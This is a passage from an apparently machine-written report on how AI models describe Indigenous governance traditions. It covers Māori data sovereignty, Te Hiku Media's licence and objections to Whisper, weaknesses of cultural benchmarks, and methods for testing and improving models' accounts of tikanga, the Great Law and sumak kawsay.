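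The example supports the objection to personas. The Native writers objected to an established author taking up space they wanted for their own work, and a model can take up far more of that space than one novelist. They were not asking for a ban on books about Native women.

Alcoff's essay also warns against declining to speak at all. She recalls a theorist invited by a university to lecture on the politics of postmodernism. Many white women and members of oppressed minorities came to hear him. He announced that, as a white man, he could not speak for the feminist and postcolonial critics who had started the debate, and lectured on architecture instead. His audience was disappointed. He avoided presumption but withheld what he knew about other people's published arguments. In much the same way, a model that leaves every question about tikanga in state courts to Māori avoids presumption but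 omits published arguments it could report.

Alcoff rejects a general retreat into speaking only for oneself, because silence also affects other people and speaking for others sometimes helps them. She mentions Rigoberta Menchú, the K'iche' Maya activist who spoke for other Indigenous communities facing mass killing in Guatemala. She also doubts that speaking about people can be fully separated from speaking for them, since a description helps determine how others see them. This is a reason not to treat the three activities in the table as fully separate, because even a careful third-person account of the Great Law has some of the effects of representation.

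In place of a rule, she asks speakers to examine four things, which can be adapted to a model:

- **The impulse to speak.** A chat assistant answers because its developer trained it to answer. The developer can decide where it should do less.
- **The speaker's position.** Where someone speaks from affects what their words mean. A model has no nation or clan, but it can make clear that it is software drawing on mainly written, often non-Indigenous sources.
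- **Accountability.** A speaker should answer for what they say. Only the company can do this for a model, and it needs some procedure for receiving criticism.
- **Effects.** The most important question for Alcoff is what the words do, and in particular whether they help to empower oppressed people.

The last question is empirical, and nobody has yet answered it for models' accounts of Indigenous government. Alcoff's approach therefore supports neither a blanket refusal nor a company's assumption that more answers are always better. It is a strong argument against an "Indigenous" persona, which hides the speaker's position by design.

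When Bhattacharjee asked about the challenges AI poses for Indigenous faculty and students, Gaertner replied that they were better suited to answer. He then discussed AI's effects from his own position as a humanist and teacher. A model could likewise direct the student to Haudenosaunee speakers and still explain what they have published.

### What Indigenous bodies asked for in 2025 and 2026

Recent statements by Indigenous organisations focus on the terms on which companies use data. The Expert Mechanism's study of May 2025 gives non-binding advice to governments and the private sector. It explicitly extends Indigenous data governance to generative AI, recommends CARE as a baseline where a people has no framework of its own, and calls for free, prior and informed consent. It also recommends that governments hold AI producers and users accountable when they violate intellectual property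 rights. It does not call on companies to stop models from describing Indigenous peoples, and it encourages investment in Indigenous-led AI projects. UN DESA's *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples’ rights in the age of AI* reports that the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, another advisory body, likewise recommended in 2025 that Indigenous peoples take a meaningful part in developing and governing AI.

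In Canada, chiefs adopted the Assembly of First Nations' resolution *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by consensus on 3 December. They want federal rules, based on OCAP, to make AI systems transparent and guarantee compensation for First Nations' data and knowledge. They complain that outsiders have used data without authorisation to make products that misrepresent First Nations languages and culture, a description that would fit the invented Cree dictionaries. They also want the rules to promote "the responsible sharing of First Nations knowledge and culture", which suggests they do not want to keep all of it out of outsiders' systems. The resolution's authority over the Great Law is uncertain, because the assembly consists largely of elected chiefs and the hereditary council at Grand River does not accept that elected councils replaced it.

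According to UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025), the AI taskforce of the Cherokee Nation in the United States linked data sovereignty to the nation's right to govern itself and recommended a questionnaire for any AI company that wants to work with the nation. The nation has since worked with several companies, and with interns from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on a service portal for its citizens and a legal assistant.

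No Indigenous data body appears to have published a comparable statement on generative AI so far in 2026. In a July guest post, Andrews (2026), a Métis copyeditor who works on reviving Michif, wrote that AI "cannot replace lived experience, cultural knowledge, or accountability". This is one person's view, and she also sees a use for AI in language work when Indigenous people lead it. The Assembly of First Nations has told its committees to produce a national strategy on AI and First Nations data by December 2026. The strategy could cover how models describe First Nations as well as the data used to train them. The 2025 resolution only touches on such descriptions, in its complaint about misrepresentation.

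## What is Te Hiku Media's position, and how far does it reach?

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that built its own language tools, publicly criticised OpenAI for using Māori recordings. Its objections are mostly about who agreed to the use of recordings of spoken Māori and who profits from it. Some of these objections also apply to a model that explains tikanga in English, but others apply only if one adds a claim that Te Hiku has not made.

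### From radio station to speech technology

Te Hiku began in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, on 10 December 1990, and belongs to five iwi: Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. Its own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), describes how it interviewed elders who were native speakers and recorded community events, such as the opening of ancestral meeting houses. At a meeting in May 2013, elders confirmed that its purpose was to pass on the Māori language of the far north from one generation to the next. About 84% of the iwi members live elsewhere, so Te Hiku put its archive online. It built its own platform because the large global ones make users sign over certain rights, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

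Transcribing the archive by hand was slow. In 2018 Te Hiku obtained public funding to teach computers Māori, which required many recordings matched to written text. It held a competition for Māori speakers and collected over 300 hours of recordings in ten days, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. ITU also says Te Hiku already had 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers, though NVIDIA says native speakers account for only about 1,000 hours of the archive. Te Hiku used its recordings to build a transcription tool and a synthetic Māori voice. Its current language-technology project, Papa Reo, has seven years of government funding from 2020, according to the public broadcaster RNZ.

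Companies soon wanted the recordings. Donavyn Coffey reported in Wired in 2021 that Te Hiku had refused to sell them to Lionbridge, an American translation company. In *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023), Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said it had turned down several companies that hoped to commercialise its data. In his view, Māori themselves should choose whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, learns their language.

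In a talk abstract on Talks.cam, Te Hiku says the recordings include stories full of traditional knowledge about science, the environment and Māori medicine. A company that bought the archive to train a voice assistant would get that knowledge along with the examples of pronunciation.

### What the Kaitiakitanga Licence allows

Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. McGill Library's *Indigenous Rights and Data Sovereignty* explains that ownership is not a traditional Māori concept. But without a licence, a corporation might have taken the data, so Te Hiku wrote the Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori duty of care for a place and its resources.

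Tahu Kukutai describes its terms in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (2024). There are versions for two of Te Hiku's apps and for the Papa Reo API, a connection through which other software can use its speech tools. Anyone who wants to use the API must sign a legally binding agreement. They can then use it for purposes such as detecting speech, as Te Hiku's own pronunciation app does, but the licence forbids:

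- surveillance and tracking
- building corpora, or large collections, of Māori text or speech
- mining Māori data
- anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty

An ordinary open-source licence would let any company build on the tools and sell the result. In its talk abstract, Te Hiku acknowledges the value of open source but notes that colonisation has limited Indigenous peoples' access to such technology. With the same free code, a company with thousands of engineers can do far more than a radio station.

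Others have applied the licence beyond speech. With Te Hiku's permission, a government innovation lab made it the default for reports, images and videos that contain mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge), according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (2021), Taiuru proposed five more licences based on Te Hiku's because he thought existing licences reflected European views of Māori society.

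The licence is a contract, so it mainly restrains people who have signed it. Developers can copy Māori audio from the web without signing it. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She concludes that Māori communities may be the best defence against misuse.

### Three questions about Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes speech in many languages. OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, as Chandran reported. The Māori audio was about 0.2% of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku's competition had collected in ten days.

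Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, responded for Papa Reo. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they ask three questions about Whisper and FLEURS, Google's set of recorded sentences in 102 languages:

1. Where did the developers get their Indigenous data?
2. Who gave them access to it?
3. Who gave them the right to make a derived work from it and release that work as open source?

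The last question would remain even if the developers had obtained every recording lawfully. An elder may agree to a radio interview, and the station may put it online, without either agreeing to let a company use it to build a transcription system for the whole world. The company can't recall the system once other people have copied it. OpenAI did not reply to Chandran's request for comment.

The criticism did not depend on Whisper being bad at Māori. According to a summary on Best of AI, Te Hiku trained Whisper further on its own recordings and greatly reduced its errors, but still said it would not use such a model in production.

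Jones does not oppose the technology itself, and Te Hiku uses NVIDIA's software. He told Chandran that generative AI tools "can absolutely assist with the revitalisation and reclamation of Indigenous languages and cultures". He was concerned that a non-Māori organisation had released a Māori speech model, and that companies were scraping data with little regard for bias or intellectual property. In RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024), Jones also called it unacceptable that global technology companies still lagged in Māori pronunciation. That complaint is compatible with his other concerns if the companies improve their Māori with permission.

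### The 2026 voice

The Māori speech model that attracted attention in 2026 came from the University of Waikato, and Te Hiku does not seem to have released a new one this year. Te Taka Keegan, a professor there, and Kingsley Eng, then his student, built a synthetic voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Google gave money for it, according to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future*. Keegan had once spent six months at Google's head office working on translation tools.

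In 1News' *'What is real?'* (2025), Keegan says he wanted an alternative to a generic, "pan-Māori" voice. Māori words vary by area, so the word for ancestor, for example, is *tupuna* in some places and *tipuna* in others. He hopes other iwi will make their own voices. In Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori led sovereign AI* (2026), he argues that AI made by academics in New Zealand is more trustworthy than the large companies' products.

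His criticism of those companies goes beyond speech. *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum feature that Andrew Pam excerpted on his blog, describes ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity as fluent in the standardised Māori of schools and television. Their developers built that ability on the work of Māori communities and academics, without permission. Keegan objects that Māori had no input and do not own the output, and that foreign technology is gaining "more and more control over the transfer of that knowledge". He and Eng therefore required that the dialect's speakers keep ownership of the voice and everything used to build it. Google's funding doesn't breach that rule, but it shows that even a project about independence from large companies may need their money.

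### "ChatGPT reo"

*Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report, examines whether Māori could run their own language models. Its closing summary warns of "ChatGPT reo", Māori language that is structurally correct but culturally inauthentic and could displace the way people really speak.

For the report, the researchers tested free models, not ChatGPT, and none was newer than Llama 3.1 (July 2024). They worked mostly on ordinary graphics cards at the university's Hamilton campus so that the data stayed in New Zealand. They trained some models further on Māori theses, translated sentences and machine-translated text, with poor results. They then gave unmodified models a Māori document to answer from. One version of Llama 3 answered a question about voyaging canoes by repeating a single meaningless word, and another often replied that it did not know. The researchers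 noted that the software that picked out relevant passages did not seem to have Māori in its vocabulary. They also used FLEURS, one of the two projects whose sources Papa Reo had questioned, which shows how little Māori data is available even to people who care about its origin.

Some of the sample answers concern Māori government, though they come from small, outdated models:

- A version of Llama 2 stated that the governments of India and Asia had made the Treaty of Waitangi.
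- A version of Google's Gemma dated the Treaty to 1849.
- Mistral 7B wrote that Tāwhiao, "the second Māori King", founded the Kīngitanga in 1858. The first king, Pōtatau Te Wherowhero, took office that year.

These answers are wrong in ways anyone can check, and two of the three were in English, so they are poor examples of fluent but inauthentic Māori.

The summary also gives precise percentages that the experiments do not support.

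| Figure in the summary | What the experiments show |
|---|---|
| 78% of models could not handle macrons, the marks over long vowels | Several cases, such as "tngata" for *tāngata* (people), but no count |
| Llama 2 70B hallucinated in 38% of its outputs | Sample answers, with no count; the only size named for them is the much smaller 7B |
| Mistral's NeMo was 82% accurate on cultural questions | Three printed answers, one of which matches the expected answer |
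| Whisper was 96% accurate on Māori speech | No accuracy score; for one clip, the software put the probability that the language was Māori at 96% |

None of these four figures should be quoted as a finding. The report also appears to be a draft, because it still contains a question to "Te Taka" about what one model's answers are like.

One percentage does come from an experiment, in which researchers trained a small model to tell authentic Māori from Google Translate output. The model was right about 98% of the time, which suggests that machine-made Māori has detectable patterns. But the translated text came from a set of instructions for chatbots, and its printed example is about an algorithm, while the authentic example is a formal greeting. The model may therefore have partly learned to tell the subjects apart.

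The worry about "ChatGPT reo" is still reasonable. Commercial assistants now write fluent Māori, which the report's models could not, and a learner who hears mostly the standardised form could lose their own iwi's dialect. But the report has no evidence of how authentic that Māori is. Fluent speakers from several iwi would have to judge it.

### Māori views on commercial models

Some Māori organisations work with large companies. In July 2026 the Māori Language Commission announced a partnership with Google to improve how Google Maps pronounces the names of cities and towns. Its chief executive, Ngahiwi Apanui-Barr, called the new voice an "exciting tool". According to Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026), the commission will be kaitiaki (guardian) of the Māori word list at first, and the partners plan to set up a wider group for that role later.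 The arrangement seems to satisfy much of what Te Hiku asks for, because a Māori body helped design the tool and looks after the data. But the commission is a state body, and some iwi might want to decide for themselves who pronounces their place names.

The Human Rights Commission's August 2026 report also found that AI could help revitalise the language and Indigenous knowledge, according to RNZ's *Human Rights Commission calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti-based approach to AI* (2026). Dayle Takitimu, who works on Indigenous rights at the commission, wants Māori to decide how others collect and use data about their communities. Her colleague Sophie Bradwell-Pollack warned of bias and of communities being "just not there" in the data behind language models.

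Others put more weight on the dangers. Taiuru told Chandran that generative AI could teach false Indigenous histories and prevent Indigenous peoples from regaining control of their data. The experts in Husband (2026), *Digital Colonisation 2.0*, fear a new form of colonisation unless stronger protections are in place. Ripeka Lessels, president of the education union NZEI Te Riu Roa, accepts that AI can be useful for learning but wants "guard rails" to protect children and Māori sovereignty. Almost all of these speakers, on both sides, support the technology only if Māori have authority over it.

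### Would the objections cover an explanation of tikanga in English?

Suppose a user asks a commercial assistant, in English, what a rāhui is. Te Hiku's objections bear on the answer to different degrees.

The **consent** objection applies whenever the developer used Māori authors' work or recordings without permission, even if the model answers in English. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* explicitly counts Indigenous knowledge, along with facts and statistics, as data that needs protection, so the objection covers what an elder explained as well as the words the elder used. It is much weaker for public documents such as the Supreme Court's judgment in Ellis or the Law Commission's account of tikanga. Evidence from Māori experts in such documents is a harder case, because they gave it for a particular purpose and Papa Reo's question about derived works could apply to it too.

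The objection to **profit** applies when a company charges for answers that rest on unpaid Māori work. It would not apply to a free model run by a charity, but making a model free doesn't remove the problem of consent. OpenAI let anyone download Whisper, and Papa Reo objected to that as well.

Te Hiku Media's argument about control of the language doesn't apply to English text, because nobody will pick up unnatural Māori grammar from an English paragraph. The paragraph could still define tapu poorly, but that is a question of accuracy. Taiuru's warning about false histories applies in any language, and a correct answer would address it.

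Jones told Chandran that the communities from which data came should decide whether anyone uses it, "and for what". If the developer had licensed every Māori text it used, shared the revenue, let communities withdraw their material and obtained their agreement to use it in a general assistant, Jones's conditions would be met and the model could explain rāhui. Under that principle, a community could also license its recordings for transcription but forbid their use in explaining tikanga, and a developer who ignored that would breach the terms. But those terms could not stop a model from explaining tikanga from other sources.

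Anyone who objects to the explanation itself must also hold that only a people, or someone it has authorised, may explain its knowledge. Te Rangihaeata Hare comes closest to this view in Te Ao Māori News' *Me rongo te reo o ngā kura Māori i ngā aratohu* (2026). Hare is principal of a Māori-language school in Rūātoki, in the homeland of the Tūhoe iwi. He says, in Māori, that AI is not Tūhoe and that Tūhoe should be left to teach Tūhoe. He worries that ideas from outside Tūhoe's territory will shape what its children learn, and adds that a computer, unlike a teacher, has no wairua (spirit). He also accepts that AI has benefits.

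Buying licences would not satisfy Hare, because he objects to who does the teaching. But he is talking about Tūhoe children in Tūhoe's own schools. An adult in Berlin who asks about rāhui is in a different position, and Tūhoe leaders such as Tāmati Kruger have explained Tūhoe concepts in English for outsiders. Hare's view would extend to that adult only if a people's authority over its own education included authority over every explanation given to anyone else, and he does not argue that it does.

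Keegan's concern about the transfer of knowledge could apply to English answers even without this premise. If young Māori came to learn tikanga mainly from a few foreign companies' assistants, those companies would have a large say in what passes to the next generation, even if every answer were accurate and every text licensed. Whether that is happening depends on how young Māori use these assistants and whether they still learn from their elders.

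A developer could not get all the permissions it needed from Te Hiku. An agreement with Te Hiku could cover the recordings it looks after for the far north, but the developer would still have to ask Tūhoe about Tūhoe's recordings.

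## How can such descriptions be tested and improved, and who should judge them?

A company that wants to know how well its model describes tikanga will probably start with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks allow one correct answer per question. That works for a question about the number of titles on the Grand Council, but not for a disputed one, such as what sumak kawsay commits a state to. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, object that most cultural tests reduce culture to trivia, and that measures such as accuracy penalise an answer that is valid in one community but differs from the reference answer.

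### What ordinary benchmarks miss

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each meant to have "a single, indisputable answer". *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) scored every question on six features, including whether it excludes oral and community knowledge. One question asks when the municipality of Sonsón in Colombia was founded. A written record establishes the year, but a history of the place that begins before the municipality would earn no credit.

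The SimpleQA benchmark has 128 questions about Colombia, and 117 of them ask for the founding date of a municipality. Zahra and colleagues traced all 117 to one contributor. Apart from the Colombian questions, only 5.4% of the benchmark concerns the global South. Encyclopedias such as Wikipedia are the main source for 73% of all its questions, and community or social sources for fewer than 0.1%.

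These counts are more reliable than the paper's main claim, that every question "requires" verification in English-language archives. On a scale from 0 to 2, every question scored 1, which means mainly English with alternatives available. Automated scoring flagged only 12.9% of questions as excluding oral knowledge, which seems far too low for a benchmark based mostly on encyclopedias.

Chatbot Arena has users vote between two anonymous replies instead of scoring replies against fixed answers. But English accounted for 76% of the 600 conversations that Zahra and colleagues sampled, compared with an estimated 26% of internet users. When both replies are wrong, a voter who doesn't know what a hapū is can still prefer the one that reads more smoothly.

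Uzor and colleagues measured how far multiple-choice scores can mislead. Their benchmark, CAB-Igbo, has 296 questions in English and Igbo about Igbo life, from kinship to funerals. The model answers each question twice, once by choosing from four options and once by explaining its answer in two to four sentences, with no options given. Some wrong options are designed to catch particular faults. For a proverb about sharing with the extended family before the nuclear family, one wrong option is to give each individual an equal portion. Others substitute a different people's custom or a generalisation about Africa.

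An Igbo linguist scored eight models' explanations for 59 of the questions. GPT-4o mini chose the right option for 87% of them but gave a fully correct explanation for only 2.3%. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97% and 26%. Some gap was inevitable, because explaining is harder than choosing and a model that guesses will pick the right option a quarter of the time. The study also relied on one rater and on models that companies have since replaced. Still, a gap of more than 70 points is too large to dismiss, and a developer who saw only the multiple-choice scores would have missed it.

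Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the other seven models' explanations and gave the same score as the linguist for language quality 91% of the time, but its scores for whether the content was true to Igbo culture were much too high. A newer model might grade better, but someone would first have to compare its grades with those of people who know the culture.

### What teachers in Hawaiʻi wanted to check

In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu what would help them check AI output. Hawaiʻi requires public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and one of the schools has a programme taught entirely in Hawaiian. In four one-hour workshops in March 2025, participants discussed output from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, and then sketched tools of their own.

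Half of the participants had already come across biased output in their work. One had asked ChatGPT to organise traditional stories for the school year, and it confused two stories about Māui. Others complained of shallow references to Hawaiʻi, history told from the US government's perspective, and pictures that made Hawaiian culture look like a thing of the past. Some objected that every child in a generated classroom looked Polynesian, when many of their pupils are white.

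The teachers wanted tools that would trace an answer's sources, show which perspectives it included or left out, and flag problems in a way that taught students to notice them. Ordinary citation tools help trace sources by identifying a document. But practitioners interpret the same proverb or story differently, so the teachers also wanted to know who had taught the author. "Because other than that, you wouldn't trust it," one said. The same problem arises with the Great Law, since a reader can't tell from a link labelled "Great Law of Peace" whether the text came from Newhouse or Gibson.

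Zhao and colleagues planned a general-purpose tool for Hawaiʻi's educators but dropped the idea after the workshops. They instead propose a browser extension connected to a community-hosted database of reported problems. The extension is still a design, so there is no evidence yet that it would help. The participants were volunteers from elementary schools on one island, and the workshops did not include students or cultural practitioners as groups.

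### A test for the three traditions

A workable test can start from the three kinds of prompt that Rivas used. For the Haudenosaunee, they might be:

- **Describe:** "How does the Grand Council reach a decision?"
- **Contrast:** "Some historians think the Great Law influenced the US Constitution, and others disagree. Explain both positions."
- **Propose:** "Design a council to manage a river, based on the Great Law."

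The tester should start a new conversation for each prompt so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. They should also write several versions of each prompt, save the full answers, and record the model version, the date, the language and whether web search was on. The judges can then use a checklist of specific things to look for in the answers.

| Tradition | Describe | Contrast | Propose |
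|---|---|---|---|
| Haudenosaunee | Follows a question between the benches and includes the clan mothers' powers | Separates Franklin's interest in the union from the borrowing of institutions | Gives the council a way to settle disagreement and remove a bad leader |
| Tikanga | Names the hapū or iwi, or keeps to widely shared concepts | Identifies the Treaty text behind each claim | Establishes who has mana over the place and how a wrong reaches ea |
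| Sumak kawsay | Attributes each definition to the people who hold it | Covers Indigenist, socialist and post-development positions | Deals with control of territory, as well as budgets and indicators |

Judges should count false statements separately from omissions, because a short answer can't include everything. If something important is missing, the tester can ask for a longer answer and see whether it appears. The tester can then use the name-swap check to find sentences that would fit almost any people.

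Testers should also give the model the same prompts about systems that are not Indigenous. Swiss federalism is a good match for the Grand Council because both join self-governing members under equally specific rules. For example, an amendment to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. If a model explains that rule directly but introduces the Grand Council as part of a worldview, it treats the two systems unequally.

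Switzerland also differs from the Haudenosaunee Confederacy in other ways, most obviously in how much has been written about it. A second control, such as San Marino, would help show whether a model hedges because a government is Indigenous or because it is less well known. Sumak kawsay is a principle as well as a set of institutions, so it needs a different control. Human dignity, the principle that opens Germany's constitution, would be a closer match than Swiss voting rules.

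### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester collects 100 answers about Indigenous systems and 100 about the controls, and finds "according to their worldview" or an equivalent phrase in 60 of the answers about Indigenous systems and 15 of those about the controls. These numbers are invented to show the calculation.

The difference is 45 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary from sample to sample, is:

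√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 0.061

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 33 to 57. This calculation assumes that all 200 answers are independent, which they would not be if the tester had written only ten prompts for each group and asked each one ten times. A prompt that mentions "traditional beliefs" might produce the phrase every time, while another prompt might never produce it. Asking both a thousand times would show almost nothing about how the model handles other wordings.

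The usual correction, which *GYROval* (2026) sets out, is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ measures how alike those answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten answers per prompt and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so each group of 100 answers carries about as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval widens by a factor of the square root of 5.5, to between about 17 and 73 points. The model still appears to treat the two groups differently, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

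*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate a standard error that allows for such groups, and *evalci* (2026) describes standalone software that does this by resampling whole groups of answers. Ten prompts are probably too few even for these methods, since *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also advises against the simple interval with fewer than a few hundred data points. A tester who can collect 100 answers per group should therefore write 100 different prompts and ask each one once, with a few repeats to see how much the answers vary.

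Coders should count attributions to a named thinker separately from attributions to a worldview, because even a precisely measured difference would not show that every label was a fault. Two people should write the coding rules before seeing the answers, then code the answers independently.

### Who judges when the community disagrees?

People from the same place or community aren't all equally good judges of every question. Most of the Hawaiʻi participants found the pineapple puzzle offensive because of the plantations' part in colonisation, but some saw no bias in it. Others had never heard of the traditional bamboo stamp that another example misrepresented. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving newcomers simpler tasks, leaving harder interpretations to people who have earned trust, and keeping a written record of disagreements.

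Someone still has to decide who has earned it. One workshop favoured oversight by state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third was interested in letting each school decide. The choice would be harder at Grand River because it has two rival councils.

Uzor and colleagues rewrote or removed any question on which the Igbo speakers could not agree. This makes scoring easier, but a test of sumak kawsay built that way would leave out most of its subject. It would be better to keep disputed questions and judge whether the answer reports the dispute fairly. For example, a supporter of each Grand River council could check how the answer presents their own side, and both could approve the same answer without agreeing on who should govern.

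When judges disagree, the tester should publish each group's scores and reasons. If Kichwa activists give an answer one out of five and Kichwa officials give it five, an average of three would hide the disagreement. Community judges don't need to decide everything. An outside historian can check whether an eclipse occurred in 1142, but a clan mother is much better placed to judge a description of her duties.

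### What judges are owed

Zhao and colleagues gave each participant a $40 gift card for a one-hour workshop, and a university ethics board approved the project. That payment may be fair for joining a discussion about teaching. Checking a company's account of tikanga line by line is expert work on a commercial product, so the company should pay for it at the rate it pays other specialist consultants. The fee should cover reading and discussion, and it should not depend on whether the reviewers approve the account.

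The consent form needs more detail than one for an ordinary survey because a judge's corrections are also useful training data. For example, an elder who explains why an answer about a rāhui is wrong has supplied a better answer. The tester should therefore ask separately for permission to use the score, publish the comments and train a model on them. The form should also explain that a company may be unable to remove comments from a model already trained on them.

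Some judges will want anonymity and others credit. In *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026), Inuit partners asked for proper attribution of their language, such as crediting an elder who develops a new term. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026), on technology research into missing and murdered Indigenous people, recommends that researchers consult tribal nations and let communities control how long the data is kept. Comments on the Grand Council are far less sensitive than that data, but a Haudenosaunee body could reasonably ask for the same control over a recording of a judge explaining a ceremony.

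### Do the proposed remedies work?

**Better prompts** are the easiest remedy. Rivas's contrastive prompts helped, but only a user who already knows the rival framework can write one. Assigning the model a persona is less promising. Uzor and colleagues tried ten Igbo personas on the multiple-choice questions, and none helped consistently. Llama 3.1 8B gained about 10 points on average, but every persona lowered the score of AfriqueQwen, the model adapted to African languages. Personas from two Igbo states scored almost the same, but the correct option was the same for both states, so the test could hardly have detected local knowledge. Asking a model to name its sources and report disagreements seems more sensible, but nobody appears to have tested that on these traditions.

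Retrieval gives a model documents to draw on when it answers. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) compared ordinary models with models that could search the web or a purpose-built collection of texts. Web search significantly improved multiple-choice scores on the norms and institutions of national cultures, but it also made stereotyped judgments more likely and did not improve human evaluators' ratings of the models' cultural familiarity. The purpose-built collection helped less because it had gaps and the software often failed to find the right material.

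These results offer some support for Rivas's reply that a model can still translate an idea after finding good sources. They don't rule out that retrieval from a small, well-chosen collection could help. A model asked about the Grand Council could work from the confederacy's own account and two versions of the Great Law, which would at least let users check its claims. To test this, judges would need to compare its answers with and without those texts, not knowing which were which.

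**Community-reviewed material** would address a weakness of web search, which may return pages that repeat the stereotypes an answer should avoid. Azin and colleagues have begun to assemble such material with Inuit partners in the Canadian Arctic. Together they developed a list of nine subject areas, including governance, which software then used to search 417 public documents. Three outside experts who work with Indigenous communities reviewed 105 of the passages it found. They considered 78% useful to communities, but only 65% were in the right category. Community members have not yet checked the material, and the chatbot it is meant to support has not been built. The project has shown that software can find candidate sources, but not yet that a model will use them well.

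Developers can also train a model further on local writing. Mora-Reyes, Drewyor and Reyes-Angulo (2025), in *Advancing Equitable AI*, did this with Mistral-7B, using 54 questions from Reddit and answers from 12 Latin American users. The model's score for "cultural expressiveness" rose from 0.49 to 0.70. The score partly rewards frequent use of Latin American keywords. More keywords don't necessarily make an answer better, since ChatGPT already used them far more often than the human respondents did.

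Mora-Reyes and colleagues report that they measured the improvement on 50 new questions. However, the "before" figures match those for the original 54 questions, and the paper describes human answers only to those 54. The improvement may therefore partly reflect questions the model had already seen. The researchers also did not recruit Indigenous reviewers as a group, and they acknowledge that future work should involve Indigenous communities directly. Anyone who tries this training with Kichwa authors' work should keep some questions out of it and have Kichwa readers judge the model's answers to those questions.
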